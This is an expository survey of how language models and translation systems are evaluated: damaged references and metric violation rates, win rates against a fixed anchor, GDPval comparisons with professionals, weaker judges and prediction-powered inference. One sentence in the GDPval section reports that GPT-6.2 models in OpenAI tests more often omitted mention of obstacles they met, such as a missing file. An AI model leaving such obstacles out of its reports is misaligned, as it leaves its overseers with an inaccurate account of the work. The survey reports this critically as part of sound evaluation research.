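Cost also limits human evaluation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that there were too many submissions for people to evaluate them all, so the organizers used automatic metrics to choose a subset. They used MQM for only two language pairs and Error Span Annotation (ESA) for the others. In ESA, annotators mark the errors and then score the translation from 0 to 100.

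In 2025, the organizers grouped translations of similar quality into clusters, and the human reference was in the top cluster for 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 pairs. The Serbian reference was in the fourth cluster, but the Icelandic and Japanese references were alone in first place, and the Icelandic one beat Gemini by 20 ESA points. Several translation agencies produced the references, which may explain some of the variation. Evaluators therefore have to establish whether the human reference is the best translation for each language pair and test.

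### Planting errors in references

To find out how metrics respond to a faulty reference, Kim and colleagues deliberately damaged references. They took German, Chinese and Korean translations of 705 English segments, which human editors had corrected, and made seven kinds of change to them, using rules for five and GPT-5.5 for the other two (reversed meanings and swapped names). In a check of 300 cases per language, native speakers preferred the original reference to the damaged one 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties.

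Each test scores the same machine translation twice, once with the clean reference and once with the damaged one. The violation rate is the share of segments on which the damaged reference gives the higher score:

**ν = (1/N) × Σ 1[M(hᵢ, rᵢ) < M(hᵢ, r̃ᵢ)]**

Here hᵢ is the machine translation of segment i, rᵢ is the clean reference, r̃ᵢ is the damaged reference, and M is the metric's score, where higher is better. N is the number of segments, and 1[...] equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If the damaged reference gives the higher score on 30 of 600 segments, the violation rate is 5%. The table shows averages over the three languages.

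| Change to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Pieces left in the source language | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Whole segment in a third language | 0% | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| Neighbouring segment in its place | 0% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Meaning reversed ("improved" becomes "did not improve") | 6% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
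| Names swapped | 98% | 95% | 27% | 23% |

The violation rate tests only the direction in which a score moves, so a low rate doesn't show that a metric is unaffected by a bad reference. The translation is the same in both tests, so a perfect measure of its quality would give it the same score twice. chrF scores fall by an average of 20 points when the reference has typing errors and by 40 when it is in the wrong language, yet the violation rate is zero in both cases.

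MetricX, a learned metric, predicts errors on a scale from 0 to 25, and replacing the reference with one in a third language changes its score by only 0.8 on average. Kim and colleagues criticize learned metrics for treating references in unrelated languages as nearly correct. But these metrics are multilingual, and a Chinese reference with the right meaning can still help them evaluate a German translation, so a nearly unchanged score may be what we want.

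### Swapped names

The study's main finding concerns named entities, such as people, places and organizations. When GPT-5.5 replaced them with others of the same type, chrF gave a higher score in 98% of cases, by an average of 43 points. The learned metrics did so in about a quarter of cases, and more often when few names had changed (38% for XCOMET and 30% for MetricX). In the real references, 87% of segments with a name error had exactly one, which is the hardest case for the learned metrics. Name errors made up 3% to 15% of the reference errors in the three WMT datasets that counted them separately.

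The size of the increase in chrF is hard to explain. If a reference names Pablo Picasso where the source names Vicente Siso, a correct translation shares fewer characters with it, so its chrF score should fall. The German example that Kim and colleagues give suggests that rewording caused the increase. The source sentence says that a device runs for about four hours on a full charge, and the altered reference adds the name "Weber" but also rewords most of the sentence. chrF also rose less where more names had changed (33 points, against 49 where the fewest had), which would make sense if rewording raised the scores and the swapped names lowered them. The experiment needs repeating with references in which only the names differ.

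The same doubt applies to system rankings. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems with clean references and again with damaged ones. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by 36. Swapped names reversed one to three pairs for XCOMET and MetricX and up to eight for chrF, which lowered its τ to (28 − 8) / 36 = 0.56. Third-language references reversed three or four pairs for the learned metrics and at most one for chrF. The small effect on chrF is surprising because it counts characters, and a German translation and a Chinese reference have hardly any in common. The other five kinds of damage reversed at most two pairs.

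The seven changes cover a median of only 38% of the errors that WMT's annotators marked in real references. Most of the rest were style errors or general mistranslations. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested real mistakes, using the two English–German references from 2024, A and B. They treated B as a translation and scored it against A on 288 segments where B had no marked errors. B's average chrF score was almost eight points lower where A had errors (52.2) than where A had none (59.9).

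The reference accounts for only part of that loss. CometKiwi, a metric that doesn't use a reference, also gave lower scores to the second group (0.895 against 0.963), which suggests that those segments were harder to translate or to judge. Kim and colleagues also report that chrF's correlation with MQM changed from 0.14 to −0.16 when A was faulty. It isn't clear what this correlation measures, since every translation in the test had an MQM score of zero.

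### Scoring without a reference

CometKiwi is a quality estimation metric, which means it scores a translation against the source text without using a reference. It can't inherit a reference's mistakes, doesn't penalize a correct translation for unusual wording, and works on texts that nobody has translated. MetricX and XCOMET can also work this way.

Kim and colleagues use quality estimation as a baseline, not as the ideal. A reference can contain information that is missing from a single source sentence, such as whether a German "sie" means "she" or "they". A metric that also uses a reference should therefore do better than one that doesn't, provided it can ignore the reference's mistakes. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for keeping references. Large language models were good at ranking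 whole systems, but established reference-based metrics were better at scoring individual segments. The two groups differ in more than whether they use a reference, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reference's value.

The accuracy of scoring without a reference also depends on how well the metric handles the language. The WMT organizers had two language models score the 2025 human references, and the Icelandic one received the second-lowest average of 13 language pairs, although human annotators rated it 20 points above the best system. One of the two models, Command A, which its developers had not optimized for Icelandic, scored it 15 points lower than the other did.

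Combining the two kinds of score didn't solve the problem with names. Kim and colleagues found that taking the lower of XCOMET's score and that of its reference-free counterpart reduced violations for single swapped names from 38% to 21%, but only by using the reference-free score for more than half of the segments. A large gap between the two scores was a good sign of some kinds of damage, such as text left in the source language, but was no better than chance at revealing swapped names. Kim and colleagues still recommend publishing both scores, since doing so takes almost no extra effort and shows where the two disagree.

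Metrics with and without references both become less reliable when developers use them to build the systems being evaluated. Before the 2025 human evaluation, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic rankings may favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them. Their rankings, which combined both kinds of metric, put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair. Human annotators later rated it considerably below the best systems. The organizers took this as evidence that automatic scores are biased, but it doesn't show which part of the system's design had raised its scores.

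### References made by machines

WMT (2026) changed how it obtains references for its competition. It encouraged translators to make references by correcting machine translations, and provided no human reference for many language pairs.

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, built substitutes, called pseudo-references, for 16 of the language pairs. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, translated 3,277 documents with various prompts, and three reference-free metrics scored the resulting candidates, about 80,000 in all. An early version of the program that picked the best candidate chose text in the wrong language for about 145 documents. Of the 198 translations it selected for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The metrics had scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh, much as Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers approved of fluent chatbot answers with wrong facts.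 A separate language-identification program removed these errors by lowering the scores of candidates in the wrong language.

Choosing between translations in the right language was harder. Kanojia and colleagues checked the three metrics against human ratings from 2025 and found that they picked the better of two translations only 56% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The human evaluation of 2026 showed how much this weakness could lower quality. The pseudo-references were within two ESA points of the strongest competing systems where the program had picked a translation by one of the most advanced models, but 14 to 17 points behind where it had picked one by a smaller model specialized in translation.

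Even so, the pseudo-references ranked systems well. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation, Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF, once with each kind of reference. Kendall's τ between the chrF ranking and the human ratings was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translations. A faulty reference can still put systems in roughly the right order if its faults lower all their scores by similar amounts.

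But the faults of a machine-made reference can favour the model that wrote it. GPT-5.5 had produced 23% of the pseudo-references and had the highest chrF score when systems were compared against them, although human annotators ranked it eighth. For the same competition, WMT planned to have people evaluate almost every submitted system and to publish no preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics.

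## Win rates against one fixed opponent

Many requests, such as writing a cover letter or planning a garden, have so many good answers that similarity to a reference is a weak measure of quality. Evaluators therefore often ask a judge which of two answers is better. Comparing every pair of M models takes M(M − 1)/2 comparisons per question, or 231 for 22 models. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used chatbot benchmarks, instead compare each model with a single fixed opponent, called the anchor, which reduces the 231 comparisons to 21.

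### From verdicts to scores

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, including requests for information and coding problems. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied it with its usual fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard 2.0 has 500 difficult user requests, such as software problems and logic puzzles, and 250 creative-writing requests. In both benchmarks, a language model reads the request and two answers, then judges which is better. Arena-Hard also allows ties and separates slight wins from clear ones.

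*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to turn these verdicts into scores. One is the win rate, which averages the verdicts, counting a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. A model with 400 wins, 100 ties and 250 losses has a win rate of (400 + 50) / 750 = 60%.

The other method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every model a strength s and assumes that

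**P(A beats B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)).**

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. With a single anchor and no ties, each model's strength minus the anchor's is ln(w / (1 − w)), where w is its win rate. A model that wins 75% of the time is 1.10 above the anchor, and one that wins 40% is 0.41 below it. The formula predicts that the first would beat the second 82% of the time, though no judge has compared them.

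Adding a constant c to every strength multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by e^c, which cancels out, so no prediction changes. Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same formula in different units. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning whether the ratings are 1,000 and 1,200 or 2,800 and 3,000. The scale has no fixed zero, so it can't show whether the models are all good or all bad.

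A perfect judge would not solve this. Suppose the judge always prefers a right answer to a wrong one and calls everything else a tie. The model then wins on positive flips and loses on negative flips, so

**win rate = ½ + ½ × (model's accuracy − anchor's accuracy).**

A win rate of 60% means the model is 20 points more accurate than the anchor. The model could be right 95% of the time and the anchor 75%, or the model 25% and the anchor 5%.

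### How the anchor changes the ranking

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much the choice of anchor matters. Five open models each judged all 231 pairings of 22 models on the 750 requests in Arena-Hard, making 866,250 comparisons in total. The researchers then ranked the models using only the comparisons with one anchor, and repeated this with each of the 22 models as the anchor.

They used Kendall's τ to compare each ranking with the same judge's full tournament and with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column is the share of informative comparisons, explained below.

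| Anchor | τ with full tournament | τ with human votes | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 58% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 51% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45% |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 | |

With Gemma, a mid-strength model, as the anchor, 5 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order compared with the full tournament, versus 21 with o3, the strongest model. τ forms an inverted U when plotted against the anchor's strength, with the strongest and weakest models making the worst anchors. This is a problem because evaluators often pick the strongest model available.

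The evidence that strong models make poor anchors is firmer than the evidence that weak ones do. All five judges produced their least reliable ranking, by both measures, with o3 as the anchor. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model in DeepSeek's tournament, was also a poor anchor with the two Qwen judges but a good one with the two GPT-OSS judges, which may have ranked it differently. On AlpacaEval, with 11 models, the worst anchor was the old Falcon 40B (0.600) and the best were Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B (both 0.964). Two versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.891 and 0.782.

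A request helps to separate two models only if they get different verdicts against the anchor. If a share p of the models beats the anchor on a request and the rest lose, two models picked at random get different verdicts with probability about 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when half the models win, but only 18% when a tenth do. In the experiment, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests. Some of these requests still separated two losing models because one lost slightly and the other clearly, so 45% of o3's comparisons were informative. With the best anchor, o3 Mini, only 61% were informative.

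This leaves too few requests to separate close competitors. Suppose one of two models does better on 55% of the requests that separate them. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% significance level, the number of informative requests needed is

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 617.

Dividing by the informative share shows that about 1,012 requests are needed with the best anchor and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard has only 750. A test that also uses the size of each win needs 930 with an average anchor, which is still more than Arena-Hard has. If one model does better on 60% of the informative requests, 251 to 341 requests are enough, so the benchmark can separate models that differ clearly.

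The full tournament is also an imperfect standard. Its τ with human votes ranged from 0.33 to 0.51, depending on the judge, so even the best judge often ranked models differently than the voters did. Changing the anchor moved τ with human votes by about 0.2 to 0.3, at least as much as replacing the worst judge with the best. Evaluators usually put far more effort into choosing the judge than the anchor.

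### Preferences that go in a circle

A ranking based on one anchor assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This assumption can fail even if the judge applies a sensible rule. Suppose three models' answers to the same question rank as follows.

| | Accuracy | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
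| Worst | C | A | B |

The judge prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria, so it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With B as the anchor, A wins and C loses, so the ranking is A, B, C. With A as the anchor, the ranking is C, A, B, and with C as the anchor, it is B, C, A. Each model ranks first under one of the three anchors, even though the judge's pairwise preferences stay the same.

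Xu and colleagues looked for non-transitive preferences in AlpacaEval, using four sets of three models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, these appeared on 4% of instructions when the models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when the models were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% for every set. The order in which the judge read the answers caused some, but not all, of these failures. Rewording the judge's instructions seems to help little. *ELSPR* (2025), a paper on cleaning judges' training data, notes that an earlier attempt with six prompts brought only limited improvement.

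Most of the inconsistencies disappeared when results were averaged over the whole benchmark. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models this way and found no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. But the ranking still depended on the anchor, and using Llama 3 70B or Claude 3 Opus as the anchor gave inconsistent rankings. This can happen without cycles if, for example, one model does better against weak opponents and another does better against strong ones, a difference that a single win rate can't show.

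### A professional's work as the opponent

The fixed opponent can also be a person. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, compares models with experienced professionals on tasks taken from the professionals' own jobs. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The professionals averaged 14 years' experience, and a typical task took them about seven hours. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file.

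For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and files, then ranked the unlabelled work of the professional and the models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

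In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won only 14% of comparisons on plain text, against 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text. Format isn't the only possible explanation, since different occupations produce different files, but Patwardhan and colleagues also found that Claude stood out for its layout and GPT-5 for its accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Prompting it to check its files for such errors, along with other instructions, raised its win rate by five percentage points, so at least part of the original gap had little to do with its knowledge of the job.

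Scores have risen quickly since then. Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives April 2026 GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two come from OpenAI's own results, according to ZDNet Korea's *오픈AI, GPT-5.5 출시…앤트로픽과 정면 비교 승부*. OpenAI has since built a second version of GDPval with longer projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra. That gap doesn't show how either model compares with the professionals.

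The professionals are now a weak anchor. If two models each beat them on 85% of tasks, independently of each other, the models' results differ on only about 26% of tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested replacing the professionals' work with work from increasingly strong models. The benchmark would still rank models, but its scores would no longer measure how they compare with a professional.

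### Better than the opponent, or good enough to use

A win rate above one half means that graders prefer the model's work to the professional's more often than not. Beating an experienced professional is stronger evidence of quality than beating another chatbot, especially since reviewers checked each GDPval task an average of five times. But two models with the same win rate can differ greatly in how often their work is unusable, which also matters to a client who needs a correct set of accounts.

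Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's and asked other experts how bad it was. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The second category, for harmful or dangerously wrong work such as a false diagnosis, made up about 3% of all ratings. In another 23%, the experts judged the model's work better than the professional's. In the remaining half or so, they judged it acceptable but weaker, so most of the work that lost was still usable.

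The difference matters for the paper's own estimate of how much time a model saves. An expert tries GPT-5 once, checks the result and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

**model's time + checking time + (1 − w) × professional's time,**

where w is the model's win rate, 39.0% for GPT-5. The professional needs 404 minutes, checking takes 109 and the model takes about 4.5, so the total is 360 minutes, and the work gets done 1.12 times as fast. But this assumes that the expert discards everything worse than a professional's work. If the expert discards only the bad and catastrophic work, at most about 18% of the total (29% of the 61% that didn't win), the same formula gives about 185 minutes, or 2.2 times as fast.

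This second figure assumes that all the winning work was usable, which nobody tested on the same scale. It also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the expert fails to notice. If the 3% applies to all of GPT-5's losses, nearly 2% of its work was catastrophic, and for a hospital or a bank the harm could outweigh any time saved.

Some faults are also hard to see in finished work. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 on GDPval, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* reports that it had a hallucination rate of 86% on a separate test of factual knowledge, compared with Claude's 36%. GPT-5.5 recalled more facts than any other model tested, but it often made up an answer when it lacked the right one. Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* describes two OpenAI tests in which the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than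 their predecessors to omit mention of an obstacle they had met, such as a missing file. A grader comparing two polished presentations could easily miss such an omission.

The tasks are also easier to start than most real work, because the request explains everything the model needs. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), another benchmark of professional work, reports that the best model scores just 12% on its tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design. This doesn't contradict GDPval, because the tasks are different and the two percentages measure different things. But it does show why a score of 85% against a professional shouldn't be taken to mean that the model can do 85% of a professional's job.

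### Why compare at all?

The main argument for comparison is that judges tend to be more consistent when they choose between two outputs than when they score each one. A strict judge might give two essays 4 and 6 out of 10 and a lenient judge 7 and 8, but both prefer the second essay. A judge can also become stricter over hundreds of essays without changing any preference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite earlier findings that scores are worse than comparisons at separating similar models and change more when evaluators change the judge or its instructions.

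More recent evidence suggests this advantage is limited. GDPval's human graders agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons, even though they were experts and took over an hour. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that consistency depends on the judge, since GPT-3.5 Turbo gave contradictory verdicts at least twice as often as GPT-4 Turbo. But none of these experiments had the same judges score the same outputs separately, so they don't show that scoring would have been more reliable. Averaging also removes much of the noise, so a ranking based on hundreds of verdicts is still useful even though single verdicts can be unreliable.

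Comparisons are steady partly because they leave out how high a standard each judge sets, and averaging can't restore that information. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is good enough needs such a standard.

When the aim is only to rank models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair if there are three or fewer, which takes no more comparisons than using an outside anchor. If a new method improves on an existing one, the existing one is the natural opponent, and there is no need to rank other models. For a long leaderboard, they recommend a mid-strength anchor. Ten requests and at least three models were enough to estimate which anchors would be informative. This estimate consistently identified the strongest and weakest models as poor anchors. The anchor has to change as models improve, because a mid-strength model will soon be weak compared with newer ones.

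Several anchors are better than one. Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to the results, which raised Kendall's τ with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.82 to 0.86. They also designed a tournament that matches a new model with opponents of similar strength, so that adding one to a list of 20 takes about 5 opponents instead of 19. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, however, adding more anchors to a randomly chosen one improved the ranking less than avoiding the strongest model as an anchor did.

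None of these changes gives the scale a zero, which requires a pass/fail threshold that doesn't depend on the opponent. Some newer benchmarks have one. In Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, one serious factual mistake, such as a made-up citation, reduces a submission's main score to zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark that Clubic describes, the test is whether the person in charge of a project would accept the model's change as it stands.

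GDPval could do the same by applying its existing severity ratings to all of a model's work instead of only the work that lost. Experts could also rate the professionals' work this way. GDPval's time and cost estimates don't account for the possibility that the professional's work is unusable, and a win rate doesn't show how often it is.

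## A weaker model used as answer key or judge

Expert verdicts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often have an existing model mark answers or pick the better of two. But the newest models, which people most want to evaluate, may be better than any model available to judge them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows mathematically that a weaker judge can rank stronger models in exactly the wrong order. Evaluators can correct its verdicts with some trusted labels, but using the judge then reduces the number of labels they need by at most half.

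### How a weaker judge reverses a ranking

Each answer has a true score, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a proxy score, which is the judge's verdict on the same scale. The scores can also record whether an answer is safe, or whether it beats another model's answer. Three numbers describe how the two scores are related for a given model:

- b is the share of the model's answers that are right.
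- p is the share of its right answers that the judge passes.
- q is the share of its wrong answers that the judge fails.

The judge bias is the average proxy score minus the average true score:

**judge bias = (1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p)**

The first term counts the wrong answers the judge passes, and the second counts the right answers it fails. A bias can make the ranking wrong only if it differs between models.

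Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right, and an evaluator uses the judge's answers as the answer key. Two other models get 85 and 90 right, including all 80 that the judge got right. The table also includes a perfect model.

| Model's true score | Both right | Only the model right | Both wrong | Score with the judge's key | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80 | 5 | 15 | 95% | +10 points |
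| 90% | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 0 |
| 100% | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | −20 points |

On a yes/no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so a model matches the key when both are right and when both are wrong. For a model that is right wherever the judge is, this gives

**score with the judge's key = judge's accuracy + (1 − model's accuracy).**

Each extra point of accuracy lowers the model's score by a point, so the key reverses the ranking. Dorner and colleagues prove their first proposition this way. The key also marks five of the 85% model's correct answers wrong and all 15 of its mistakes right.

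The proposition assumes that the better models have no negative flips relative to the judge. Earlier research found this mostly true of classifiers, but Cacioli's comparison of Llama versions showed that it is less true of language models. A model that improves by fixing mistakes the judge doesn't make will match the key more often. If the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, a model that gets 75 of those and 10 of the other 20 right has a true score of 85% and the same score with the key. A model that gets all 80 and the same 10 right scores 90% on both, so the key ranks the two models correctly. A weaker judge is therefore most misleading when models improve on the questions it gets wrong.

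### GPT-4 and Llama 3 as answer keys

Dorner and colleagues tested this in 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They simulated several better models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers, then scored Claude and the simulated models against GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were right. This heavily distorted the ranking. In a more realistic test, they scored the ten best models on a public leaderboard against the answers of Llama 3 70B, 79% of which were right. The ranking was again badly wrong, though not fully reversed. The proof doesn't strictly cover either test, because the questions have four options and the models may get some questions wrong that the judge gets right.

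The researchers simulated a much less accurate judge, which gave the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. It did better, ranking the models almost perfectly. On yes/no questions, such a judge would give the 85% model a score of 57% (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15) and the 90% model a score of 58%. Random errors shrink the gap from five points to one but don't reverse it, so it is detectable with a large enough test. A real judge probably makes most of its errors on harder questions, which are also where better models gain their lead.

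### Why accurate verdicts don't protect a ranking

Developers often justify using a judge by showing how often its verdicts match experts' verdicts. Dorner and colleagues call this rate "agreement", but "verdict accuracy" avoids confusion with how often a model's answers match the judge's. In the yes/no example, the judge's verdicts are 80% accurate for all three models, yet the judge reverses their ranking.

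Verdict accuracy measures how often a judge errs but not which models the errors favor. Model judges on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench are 85% accurate. At that accuracy, errors could raise one model's score by up to 15 points and lower another's by up to 15, so without further information the ranking is certain only for models more than 30 points apart. To rank two models two points apart with certainty, the judge would need to be more than 99% accurate on both.

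A judge's verdicts can be mostly accurate and still useless. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random. The verdicts are right 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time and the judge bias is zero, but they contain no information about which answers are right. Dorner and colleagues suggest using the average of p and q instead. It is 50% for this random judge and 47% for the judge that marked the 85% model.

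### Correcting a judge with trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap verdicts with a few trusted ones. It has four steps:

1. The judge marks a large sample of the model's answers and passes 82% of them.
2. Experts mark a small random sample and find that 78% are right.
3. The judge marks the same small sample and passes 84%, which is 6 points too many.
4. The evaluator subtracts this bias from the result for the large sample.

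**estimate = 0.82 − (0.84 − 0.78) = 0.76**

The estimate is below the experts' 78% because the judge passed fewer answers in the large sample than in the small one, which suggests that the small sample happened to contain slightly better answers than usual. The method is right on average even with a very biased judge, because the bias affects both of the judge's averages and cancels out. The trusted sample must come from the model under evaluation, since the bias can differ between models.

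A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. With N cheap verdicts and n trusted labels, its variance is

**Var(proxy score) / N + Var(true score − proxy score) / n.**

A large N makes the first term negligible. The second depends on how well the judge tracks the true scores, and for a poor judge it can be larger than the variance of the experts' average alone. An improved version therefore takes a weighted average of the two estimates, here 0.76 and 0.78. With the best weight, it is never less precise than using the experts alone. If cheap verdicts are unlimited, each trusted label is worth

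**1 / (1 − ρ²)**

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy score and the true score. If ρ² is 0.2, for example, 400 trusted labels are as good as 500. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples of verdicts.

Arun Chaganty and colleagues had described an equivalent method in 2018 and used it to correct BLEU and similar metrics. It reduced the number of human labels needed by only about 10%, because those metrics correlated poorly with human ratings.

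### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdict accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score. In that case, an evaluation that would need 1,000 trusted labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, even if the judge marks millions of answers.

To see why, suppose a model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the judge's verdicts on them are also 90% accurate. The most useful such judge fails all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. The 80 answers it passes are all right, but half of the 20 it fails are also right, and its verdicts don't show which. A yes/no quantity that is true with probability r has variance r(1 − r). Before the judge's verdicts, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Afterwards, it is zero for the 80 passed answers and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the 20 failed ones, which averages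 0.05. Each trusted label is therefore worth at most 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 labels without the judge.

The proof works the same way for any b. If an answer is right with probability r, given the judge's verdict, then someone who guesses "right" with probability r will be wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), which is twice the remaining variance. Dorner and colleagues show that if the verdicts are no more accurate than the model, such guesses are wrong at least as often as the model, whose error rate is 1 − b. The average remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. Dividing it by the original variance, b(1 − b), gives at least 1/(2b), which is at least one half because b is at most 1.

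Many judges save far fewer trusted labels. If the model is right wherever the judge is, as in the yes/no example, each trusted label combined with the judge is worth at most 1.125 trusted labels used alone. For the 85% and 90% models, the formula gives a gain of about 1%.

In the 2024 experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain reached a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often well below two. It helped to have Llama 3.1 405B give probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts. The gain then slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was better than the judge.

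The limit assumes that the estimate is unbiased, that evaluators choose the trusted samples at random, and that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. It rises gradually as the judge improves relative to the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each trusted label worth up to four. Dorner and colleagues suggest looking for larger gains in tasks that are easier to check than to do, or where there is enough data to train a specialized judge. They also applied the method separately to each of MMLU's 57 subjects, in case a judge that was weaker overall was stronger in some of them. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the gain was less than twofold in every subject.

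### Accepting some bias for a steadier estimate

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give up the requirement that the estimate be unbiased. They estimate how often a model fails together with two properties of the judge: how often it catches a failure and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose a judge flags 24% of answers as failures, catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. If f is the failure rate, then

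0.24 = 0.8f + 0.1(1 − f),

which gives f = 20%. When there are few trusted labels, the judge's catch rate is uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, the failure rate could be anywhere from 16% to 28%. Limiting the catch rate to between 70% and 90% narrows this to between 17.5% and 23%.

Shen and colleagues set such limits using the trusted sample itself, choosing ranges that have a 75% chance of containing the true value. A range that misses the true value can bias the estimate, but the limits also make the estimate vary less from sample to sample. Its mean squared error, which includes both bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. When they grouped answers by the judge's confidence and set separate limits for each group, the error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative.

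The theorem doesn't apply to this method, because the method's estimates can be biased. But the improvement is modest, and if the remaining bias differs between models, it could still put models of similar quality in the wrong order.

### Style bias and self-preference

Prediction-powered inference measures a judge's total bias without identifying its causes. If evaluators know a cause, they can try to remove it directly. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured several causes using pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

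| Judge | Formatted over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

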